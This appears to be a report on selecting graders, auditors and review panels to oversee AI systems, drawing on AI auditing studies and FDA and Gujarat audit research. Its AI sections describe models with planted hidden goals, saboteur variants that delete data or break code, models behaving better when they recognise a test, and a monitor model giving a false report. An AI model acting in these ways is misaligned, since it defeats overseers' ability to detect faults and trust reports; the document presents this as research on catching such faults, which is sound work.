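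A model may also favour its developer rather than text like its own. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and judge models scored how favourable each response was. Some companies have worse scandals and some models are more favourable to every company, so the researchers adjusted for both when estimating how much each company's models favoured it. On their scale, 1 would mean that a company's models were wholly favourable to it and wholly unfavourable to the others. The estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not clearly favour their developers. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and method in advance, so they are unlikely to have found the pattern by trying many analyses.

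Finke and Casper also checked the judge models, which saw the responses without the names of the models that wrote them, and found no such bias. This fits with Anthropic's test, where naming Claude as the author had only a tiny effect. Leaving names out of the prompt therefore seems to remove most of the risk from grading, with little effort.

Names are harder to leave out of an audit than out of marking. An auditing model may have to read a developer's documents and write a report on that developer's product, which is more like discussing a news story than marking an anonymous answer. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least bias, so the problem may be fading. Finke and Casper point out that newer models may instead be better at recognising when they are being tested.

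A principal can borrow the same reasoning to test a candidate grader. Take work by the candidate's own family and by others, and get reference scores for all of it from correct answers or from trusted people. Then calculate

lean = (candidate's score − reference score, for its own family) − (candidate's score − reference score, for other families).

Suppose the candidate gives its own family's work 7.8 on average and other work 7.0, while the reference scores are 7.5 and 7.1. It scores its family's work 0.3 too high and other work 0.1 too low, so its lean is 0.4. A grader that scores everyone 0.3 too high has no lean by this measure. Running the test with and without authors' names helps to find the cause. If the lean disappears without the names, the grader is favouring a name, and leaving names out fixes the problem. Any lean that remains comes from style or shared error and requires a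 different grader.

### Adding a second model to check the first

Sometimes a principal already has a grader, chosen for its price or because of a contract, and can only add another model to check its verdicts. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *Chain-of-Models*, with Qwen2.5-72B as the existing grader. They inserted a misleading cue into each question, such as a remark that most people chose option B or that the user believed B was right. A second model then saw the question, the cue and the grader's full reasoning, and gave the final answer.

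The models that best resisted the cues on their own were not always the best at correcting the judge. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the factual questions correctly despite the remark about the majority, but only 40% after reading the judge's reasoning. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the four kinds of cue, scoring 88.7% with the majority remark. But when the cue was the user's own opinion, it scored 64%, slightly below the unaided judge's 65.5%, while GLM-5 reached 89%.

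A written argument can evidently mislead a model that would have found the right answer alone. METR's main AI analyst may have had a similar weakness, since it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose logs it was reading. A principal should therefore test a candidate on the kind of material it will review, including plausible reasoning that leads to wrong answers. The critic-versus-judge test does much the same for debate.

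Wang and colleagues expected auditors from a different model family than the judge to do better than auditors from the same family, but their results support this only weakly. In the same-family test, the large Qwen model audited a much smaller one, while the other auditors all checked the large Qwen model, so the results aren't comparable. Auditors that behaved less like the judge weren't clearly better either. Kimi-K2.5 behaved least like the other models, yet it was a poor auditor against two of the cues. GPT-4o was about as close to the Qwen judge in behaviour as models from a single family usually are to each other, and it was the best auditor against three.

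Matching the auditor to the weakness did help. When Wang and colleagues used separate test questions to choose the best auditor for each kind of cue, final accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% with no auditor. This method requires knowing which kind of cue a question contains. A principal will often know roughly, for instance because users' opinions appear only in certain kinds of conversation.

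### Testing auditors on planted faults

A grader is given the work it judges, while an auditor must first get the overseen model to reveal its faults. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, pairs an auditor model with a judge model, as in the audit of Mythos 5.1. The auditor simulates the users and tools. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models in 111 scenarios, and acknowledges that using current AI models as auditors limits what such tests can find.

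Part of an auditor's skill is making its scenarios believable, because some models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduces more realistic scenario descriptions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before sending them. Together they produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test. Some models may notice a test without remarking on it, and the effect on those cases is unknown.

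An audit that finds nothing may mean that the model has no fault or that the auditor missed one. Researchers tell these apart with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* reports that in 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and that three of four human teams found it. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can repeat a game with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure its success rate and compare tools.

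In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on unfamiliar models. Another agent, which holds hundreds of exploratory conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, partly by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

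*AuditBench* tests auditors on a much wider range of faults. It uses 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The versions cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to admit them. The auditor, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

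The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a helper model write many openings for raw text outside the chat format, which the overseen model then continued. Another tool had the overseen model write the user's next message, which exposed a behaviour that the auditor rarely found by chatting. The overseen model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The users the model invented often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor began to test how the model treated people from different companies.

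The auditor often failed to make good use of its tools and information. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could request raw text continuations itself, without a helper to write the openings, it never did. Summaries of earlier Petri conversations lowered its success rate to 30.9%, because it spent its time on the suspicions they raised and asked fewer questions of its own. A principal should therefore test a model together with its tools and instructions, since the measured skill depends on all of them.

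Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type has faults most like real ones. These rates are better for comparing auditors than for predicting how many real faults an audit will catch. Every *AuditBench* model has a planted fault, so the test doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none.

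In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an auditor on sound models as well as saboteurs. They made five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage work done for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Anthropic's own version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each variant. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five variants correctly.

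The automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall summaries omitted it for the other two, and their average scores looked like those of the sound models. All five variants misbehaved more than a normal Claude model, which made the sabotage harder to spot. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, so this was an easier test than catching deliberate concealment.

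| Test | Auditor | Overseen models | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Teams of people | One model with a planted goal | 3 of 4 teams |
| Hidden goal | One AI agent | The same model | 13% of attempts |
| Hidden goal | Many AI agents, pooled | The same model | 42% of attempts |
| *AuditBench*, chat only | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 versions of Llama | 35.5% of attempts |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 versions of Llama | 58.0% of attempts |
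| Sabotage | Anthropic's automated audit | Five versions of Claude | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Sabotage | The same audit and a researcher | Five versions of Claude | 3 of 3, no false accusations |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the tests had different faults, tools and rules. But in both tests that included people, they found faults that a single automated audit usually missed.

### An auditor from the developer's family or from outside

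An auditing model from the developer's own model family usually works inside the company, where it can use tools and records that outsiders lack. This makes it easy to confuse the benefits of access with the benefits of using a model from the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5 could examine the internal workings of the models in *AuditBench*, even though another company had built them, because they were Llama models, which anyone can download. A developer could likewise give another company's model full access to its own models.

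Some kinds of access help an auditor more than others. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered a model's internal activity were less useful than the best tools that only exchanged text with it. The internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on the hardest. In the hidden-goal game, however, Anthropic found that such tools were key to winning, along with a search through the overseen model's training data. The *AuditBench* auditor could not search training data. Training data may therefore be among the most valuable things a developer can share with an auditor, and developers rarely publish it. Even the best text-only tools need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, because they make the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation.

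Inside knowledge also helps an auditor know where to look. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the saboteurs behaved worst on Anthropic's own projects and did little harm on most other work, although some sabotage spread to unrelated programming work. An auditor that couldn't imitate a task inside Anthropic would have had fewer chances to see the sabotage.

The main reason to choose an overseer from an outside model family is that its blind spots may differ. A developer's own models may also be poor auditors even if they are otherwise sound. In one scenario, a variant that Treutlein and colleagues had not trained to sabotage anything was assigned to monitor another system and gave a clearly false report. This was a single conversation, but it shows why a principal should test candidates as overseers as well as in general.

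None of these experiments changes the auditor's family while keeping everything else the same. *AuditBench* would make that fairly easy, because it also planted the same behaviours in a Qwen model. Someone could give a Llama auditor and a Qwen auditor the same tools and have each investigate the altered models from both families. If each did worse on its own family, after allowing for differences in the auditors' overall skill and the models' overall difficulty, that would be good evidence of shared blind spots.

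A developer can combine its own models with competitors' models as auditors and graders. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each run all 181 scenarios with each model being tested. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored each conversation, which gave 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about equally well and better than the rest. This result is more convincing than it would have been with only Claude judges. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that its results don't depend on any AI developer.

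Secrecy makes it harder for a company to mix graders from different developers, because sending internal records to a competitor's model means sending them to the competitor. A developer could avoid this by running a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Such a model will often be weaker than the developer's best, so its value depends on whether it catches enough of what the stronger model misses.

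### Choosing a pair of graders

Suppose a developer's current grader catches 80 of 100 planted faults. The developer can add a newer model from the same family, which catches 85, or a model from another company, which catches 70. The newer model catches the same 80 faults as the current grader, plus 5 of the 20 that the current grader misses. The outside model catches only 58 of those 80, but 12 of the other 20.

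| Graders, where either can raise a flag | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Current grader alone | 80 |
| Current grader and newer model from the same family | 85 |
| Current grader and outside model | 92 |

The outside model is the better second grader, even though it is 15 points weaker on its own. If the developer could use only one grader, it should replace the current one with the newer model. The developer should choose a second grader by how many of the first one's misses it catches, and mixing model families helps to the extent that it raises this number. If the newer model had caught 14 of the 20 misses, it would have been the better second grader despite sharing a family with the first.

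This test needs many cases. With only 20 missed faults, a result of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 80%, so a principal should plant several hundred faults if the decision matters. The test should also include plenty of sound work, because adding a grader adds false alarms. If each grader wrongly flags 5% of sound work and they never flag the same piece, the pair flags 10%.

When planting faults is too expensive, CAPA is a rough substitute because it needs only the two models' answers to ordinary questions with known solutions. Those questions should resemble the real work, since two models whose mistakes are unrelated in chemistry can still make the same mistakes in code. The principal should repeat the measurement whenever it replaces the grader or the overseen system.

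If both graders can flag cases, a person should settle their disagreements and check a random sample of the cases both passed.

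## Filling a human review panel

When AI graders disagree, or a developer has to decide whether to release a model, people usually make the final judgement. It is hard to fill a panel for this with people who know the subject well and have never worked for, invested in or taken money from the companies involved. McComas and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, call this the shared pool dilemma, because regulators and companies want the same experts.

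The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold, has faced this dilemma for decades. It asks committees of outside experts, most with eleven to thirteen members, to vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe enough, and then makes the final decision itself. The committees meet in public, so researchers have been able to compare members' votes with their financial interests.

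A principal has four main options for handling an expert with a stake in the verdict. The FDA's versions of the first three appear in older FDA documents and in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

- Exclude the expert. US law generally bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child.
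- Admit the expert and disclose the stake. The FDA can waive the bar if it needs the person's expertise or considers the interest too small to matter. It then has to publish the details at least 15 days before the meeting.
- Let the expert advise but not vote. The FDA has granted limited waivers of this kind, and its committees may also include a non-voting member who represents industry.
- Balance opposed stakes, by seating someone who would gain from approval beside someone who would gain from rejection.

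### How a shared interest spoils a majority vote

Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. The probability that a majority is right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. Under the same assumption, the probability is 97.2% for three experts who are each right 90% of the time.

Now suppose the experts all hold shares in the developer, and this interest dictates all three votes in a share c of cases. If the dictated verdict is right half the time, the expert panel is right with probability

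0.972 × (1 − c) + 0.5 × c,

which falls below 89.6% once c exceeds about 16%.

At that point each expert is still right about 84% of the time, more often than any of the independent reviewers. An expert judging alone would keep that advantage until c reached 25%. If c is between 16% and 25%, a principal who compares candidates one by one will choose the experts and end up with a less accurate panel. The experts' shared interest makes them all err on the same cases, and voting corrects only the mistakes that members make separately.

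The table shows how often different panels reach the right verdict when an interest determines the affected members' votes in 0%, 10% or 25% of cases.

| Panel | 0% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Three experts with the same interest | 97.2% | 92.5% | 85.4% |
| Three experts with unrelated interests | 97.2% | 94.7% | 89.6% |
| Two experts with opposed interests, one with none | 97.2% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
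| One expert with an interest, two independent reviewers | 92.8% | 91.5% | 89.6% |

A three-expert panel does very well when two members have opposed interests, because their votes cancel out and the third expert decides. This requires the third expert to have no stake. The other two experts' stakes must also affect the same cases and be about equally strong, which a principal can rarely guarantee.

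Two of the example's assumptions matter a lot. An interest in a developer's success nearly always favours passing its system, so it causes errors mainly on faulty systems. If the interest always produces a pass, the experts catch 0.972 × (1 − c) of the faulty systems and fall behind the independent reviewers when c is only 8%. But the independent reviewers' mistakes may be related, because people who lack the same technical knowledge tend to miss the same faults. If all three always erred together, their panel would be right only 80% of the time, and the experts would stay ahead until c reached 36%.

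The example also shows a weakness in letting an expert advise without voting. If three independent reviewers all follow one adviser, the panel is right only as often as the adviser, which is 90% of the time at best. The reviewers would do better to vote on their own judgement if the adviser's interest determined the advice in more than 1% of cases. An adviser helps most when the reviewers can check the advice, for example when it identifies a specific fault.

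### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 FDA committee members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no financial ties. For members who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had odds 4.97 times as high.

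The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) expresses the same results as probabilities. Members had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor overall, 63% if they had ties only to the sponsor, and 84% if they served on its advisory boards. According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), members who owned part of the sponsor or were paid to speak for it also tended to vote more favourably. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors voted less favourably than members with no ties.

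These figures give a rough idea of c. If an interest produces a vote for the sponsor whenever it operates, it would have to operate in about 23% of votes to raise the rate from 52% to 63%. That is above the 16% limit for three experts with the same interest and just below the 25% limit for experts whose interests operate in different cases. The comparison assumes that the tie caused the whole difference, and nobody knows whether real committee members differ in skill as much as the reviewers in the example.

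Ties to several companies may be less harmful than ties to one because the competing interests cancel out, or because someone with many clients depends less on each. But the evidence for a difference between members with ties on both sides and members with ties to the sponsor alone is weaker than it looks. Based on the published p-value, the true ratio for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.75, which includes the 1.49 for the second. The advisory-board ratio is even less certain, with a range of about 1.6 to 15. A principal can reasonably prefer a consultant to several developers over a consultant to only the one under review, but shouldn't assume that a consultant with several clients is free of bias.

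### What happened when the FDA excluded more experts

A 2007 law limited the number of waivers the FDA could grant, and Congress removed the limit in 2012. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, studied 416 drug evaluations and found that between 70% and 90% of meetings had included at least one member with a conflict of interest. The share fell to 29% in 2008 and 3% in 2010. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply as a result, and that members became more likely to vote for approval. Supporters of the law had expected them to become less likely to do so.

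Less expert members may have missed weaknesses in the sponsors' evidence, as weak overseers tend to. However, more approvals don't necessarily mean more mistakes, since the new members might have been correcting excessive caution. The drugs under review also changed from year to year. In mid-2007, the FDA also began having members vote simultaneously instead of in turn, which may account for part of the difference.

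Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) had predicted the loss of expertise in an earlier study for the FDA, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*. They scored 124 committee members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on this index, and those without averaged 0.31. They also looked for people to replace 17 members who had waivers. They found 70 candidates who were at least as expert as the average member with a waiver, but many would have needed waivers too. The researchers called the prospect of panels without conflicts "speculative".

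They also found almost no relation between a member's expertise and the dollar value of the conflict. This suggests that a panel could turn away the people with the largest stakes and accept some with small ones while losing little expertise. The FDA's limit on the stakes it could waive fell from $100,000 to $50,000 after the 2007 law.

Excluding people has since become routine in some fields. GAO counted 496 invitations to meetings of the FDA's opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025. Those invitations led to only 15 recusals and one waiver. The cancer drugs committee needed 24 waivers over a similar period. These numbers leave out experts the FDA never invited because of their ties, so they don't measure how much skill the committees gave up.

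### Why the studies disagree

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affect their votes. One reason is that researchers disagree about which way a conflict would push a vote. Suppose a member owns shares in a competitor of a drug's sponsor and votes against the drug. A researcher who counts every vote for approval as a favour to industry would see independence, while one who asks which company would gain would see bias.

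Golec and Cooper found that 89% of the conflicts on the committees in their data between 2002 and 2012 involved a competitor and 25% involved the sponsor (some involved both). A study that pools these conflicts mixes reasons to vote for a drug with reasons to vote against it. The definition of a conflict can also reverse the result. Cooper and Golec found a weak tendency for members with conflicts to vote for approval when they used the FDA's narrow measure, but a significant tendency to vote against it when they used a broader one.

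Researchers also count votes differently. Pham-Kanter included every question put to a committee, as many as 17 in some meetings. Golec and Cooper objected that meetings with many questions could largely determine the result, so they counted only the vote on whether to recommend the drug. Their approach gives each drug equal weight but leaves fewer votes for detecting bias.

A more basic problem is that conflicts of interest don't arise at random. Companies seek out capable people, and the FDA grants waivers when it needs rare expertise, so members with ties may differ from the others in skill and judge different kinds of drugs. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, try to separate these effects with a statistical model of voting. They estimate that members with ties are both more skilled and more inclined to vote for a drug, and that removing the ties would change votes only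 slightly. Li found something similar in grant review at the National Institutes of Health.

None of the studies has ground truth, because nobody knows for certain which drugs deserved approval. Golec and Cooper used the FDA's final decision as a substitute. When the FDA approved a drug, members with conflicts were about 40% less likely to have voted against it than other members. But the FDA had heard the committee's advice before deciding, and it may share some of the committee's leanings. The institute that published this research also had a Pfizer lawyer on its board. Golec and Cooper mention a study by Susan Moffitt that points the other way. It found that drugs reviewed by committees with conflicted members had more safety problems later. The FDA may have needed those experts for its riskiest drugs, so this finding isn't conclusive either.

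Even a real bias may not change a committee's decision. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier study in which Lurie and colleagues removed the votes of conflicted members from 76 drug meetings and found that every outcome stayed the same. Conflicted members were usually a minority. But this method leaves everyone else's vote unchanged, so it does not account for any influence that the conflicted members had on the discussion.

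The evidence about members of the public who speak at these meetings is much clearer. Across the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The likely reason is selection, since a company can pay for its supporters, but not its critics, to travel to a meeting. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* summarises a study in which 82% of all speakers backed approval, as did 99% of patients and relatives with experience of the drug. A panel that hears from users of an AI system should choose them itself, because a developer's selection will be favourable even if each user is sincere and unbiased.

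### Whether reviewers notice their own bias

Rules about conflicts would matter less if honest reviewers could correct for their own interests. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this first on 139 professional auditors, who judged five sets of accounts that stretched the accounting rules. Some auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and the others that an outside investor had. The company group accepted 29% of the accounts, and the investor group accepted 21%. The cases were hypothetical. They also had no agreed right answer, so the gap could reflect leniency in the company group, harshness in the investor group, or both.

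In a second experiment, volunteers acted as buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company that independent experts had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private estimate and earned $3 extra if it was close to the experts' figure. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents probably believed these private estimates, since they could gain only by being accurate.

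The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. Whether agents received a fixed fee, a share of their client's gains or a chance of future business made no clear difference to their private estimates. The experiment had only 56 agents, too few to rule out a moderate effect of pay, and the $3 reward for accuracy was small. Still, the experiment suggests that working on someone's behalf can bias a person's judgement even when no money depends on the outcome.

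In one survey described by The New York Times, only 5% of cancer radiation specialists thought that gifts might influence them, but a third thought that gifts would influence their colleagues. A reviewer's assurance that they can stay objective is therefore weak evidence that they will, even if it is sincere.

### What disclosure does

Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves it in place and relies on the person hearing the advice to allow for it. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser, and earned more for closer guesses. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. People who learned of this conflict did not discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed.

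Suppose a jar holds $20 and an adviser with an undisclosed interest suggests $24, which the listener accepts. If the adviser discloses the interest and then suggests $28, the listener might take off $3 to allow for bias and settle on $25, which is further from the truth. Advisers may exaggerate after disclosure because they expect a discount, or because they feel less responsible for someone they have warned.

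*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further experiments, and Sunita Sah repeated part of that work in 2019. The replication record for the 2011 paper lists Sah's attempt as successful. Like the original researchers, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure led listeners to discount the advice more. She also found little sign that it made their estimates less accurate, so disclosure may more often be useless to listeners than harmful.

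Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe other experiments in which disclosure did reduce bias when listeners received feedback, advisers had reputations to protect or listeners could punish bad advice. They argue that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to catch an adviser lying, whereas most biased professionals give advice that they can plausibly defend. Cain is defending his own earlier results here, but the criticism is fair and helps explain why the findings differ. It also suggests that disclosure would be more useful if the principal slipped cases with known answers into a reviewer's work, which would help distinguish some bad verdicts from merely debatable ones.

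Disclosure may also discourage people from forming ties, although the evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research linking state disclosure laws to lower drug-company payments to doctors who received less than $100 and higher payments to those who received more. If reviewers of AI systems responded the same way, disclosure would discourage only the least worrying ties.

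A more promising remedy comes from 2011 experiments by Cain and colleagues, in which people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. A panel could ask two experts, one with a stake and one without, to write separate assessments, then give both to the voters at the same time.

### Staff, contractors and academics

AI developers rarely publish how individual reviewers vote, so nobody can yet repeat these studies on the people who review AI systems. The drug committee studies and the experiments are the best guide available, and they suggest different precautions for different reviewers.

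Employees who hold shares in the developer are tied to a single company whose product is under review, the kind of tie that looked worst in Pham-Kanter's data. Their stakes can also be far larger than those of FDA members. Among the members with waivers whom Ackerley and colleagues studied in 2007, the median conflict was worth $14,500. An employee with $1 million in shares would hold 20 times the FDA's later limit of $50,000. Selling the shares would help, but experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that the employee might still see the product from the company's side.

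Employees may still be the people best able to find faults. In the test by Treutlein and colleagues, an Anthropic researcher identified every saboteur. But the saboteurs were planted, and the researcher had no reason to spare any of them. The result is good evidence of skill but little evidence of how the same person would judge a product whose failure would harm colleagues. A sensible division of labour is for staff to search for faults and explain the system, while people without a stake decide whether it passes.

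Employees who lose their vote can still influence the panel. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA regards discussion as a committee member's main contribution. Panel members could therefore record a provisional vote before they hear from staff, so that the principal can see which votes changed and ask why.

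Contractors who earn a fixed sum per task usually gain nothing directly from a developer's success, but they do gain from finishing quickly. Suppose a task pays $5, passing an answer takes 10 minutes, and flagging a fault takes 25 because the contractor must write an explanation. Passing then earns $30 an hour and flagging earns $12. Every contractor on the same terms has this incentive, so adding more of them to the panel recreates the problem of a shared interest. Paying by the hour, or paying separately for the explanation, removes most of the gap in pay.

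Contractors who hope for more work have a further reason to please whoever hires them. In the company-sale experiment, agents who hoped for future business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for other agents. Most of the changes they suggested made it even more favourable to the client. Contractors can also lack the necessary skill, as did the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues.

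Independent academics appear to have the fewest conflicts of interest, but a principal should look beyond their personal finances. Patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees seldom have direct ties to drug companies, but Kanter and Mankowitz found that between 2013 and 2022, 38% of meetings included a representative who was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. In 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the sponsor itself. The representatives often did not disclose their links to these groups at the meetings. Similarly, an AI researcher could own no shares in a developer but run a laboratory on its grants or free computing time, or have students who hope to work for it.

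Academics can also have a stake in their own published opinions. In *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of their 2019 article, Cooper and Golec found that members' expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted votes better than their financial interests did. Someone who has argued for years that a type of AI system is dangerous, or that the danger is exaggerated, may find it hard to reach the opposite verdict. Excluding everyone with a known opinion would remove much of the field, so it is more practical to balance opinions on the panel. Opinions are also easier to balance than shareholdings, because there are capable people on both sides.

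A principal cannot replace these precautions by measuring each reviewer's bias directly, as a developer can with an AI grader, because people review too few cases. Detecting an 11-point lean like the one in the FDA data would take roughly 300 votes on systems from a company the reviewer has ties to, and another 300 on comparable systems from other companies. An FDA committee that meets five times a year would hold only 20 meetings in a member's four-year term. Principals therefore have to set rules for whole categories of stakes, and should publish them. GAO criticised the FDA because it withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. Publishing the rules matters more when a developer picks the panel that will judge its own system, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether it had excluded its friends as readily as its critics.

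## Appointing and paying outside auditors

A principal who can't find enough disinterested individuals for a panel can turn to an outside organisation. Even if its staff own no shares in the developer, their employer may need the developer's goodwill. How much it needs that goodwill depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who can dismiss it and who controls what it sees.

Suppose an audit firm earns $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, which costs the firm $200,000 on average. A false clean report costs it nothing unless someone exposes it, in which case the firm loses all its business, worth $4 million. The false report is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%. A principal can change this by making exposure more likely, or by taking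 the choice of auditor away from the client so that a harsh report no longer loses the firm any work.

The developer's control over access affects an auditor's skill as well as its incentives. An auditor that sees only what the developer offers will miss faults it could otherwise have found, and if it fears losing access, it has a reason to soften its criticism.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe working with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in India, to change how auditors were hired. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid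 the auditor.

Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, the most common type in the study.

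The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system had these parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
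- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves, so they had no clients among them to protect.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

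Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' reports with independent readings. The table shows the results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, where an auditor might place a made-up figure to pass a plant without attracting attention.

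| Share of readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded this limit, while the back-checks put the share at 59%. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but some remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

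About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. That figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

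### What no single part can take credit for

The experiment introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together, and its sample was too small to test them separately. It therefore can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A regulator that copied only one of them might get much less improvement, or none. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, back-checks do little if an auditor still gains clients by being lenient, and without checks an auditor can easily take a higher fee without doing better work. The argument makes economic sense, but the experiment didn't test it.

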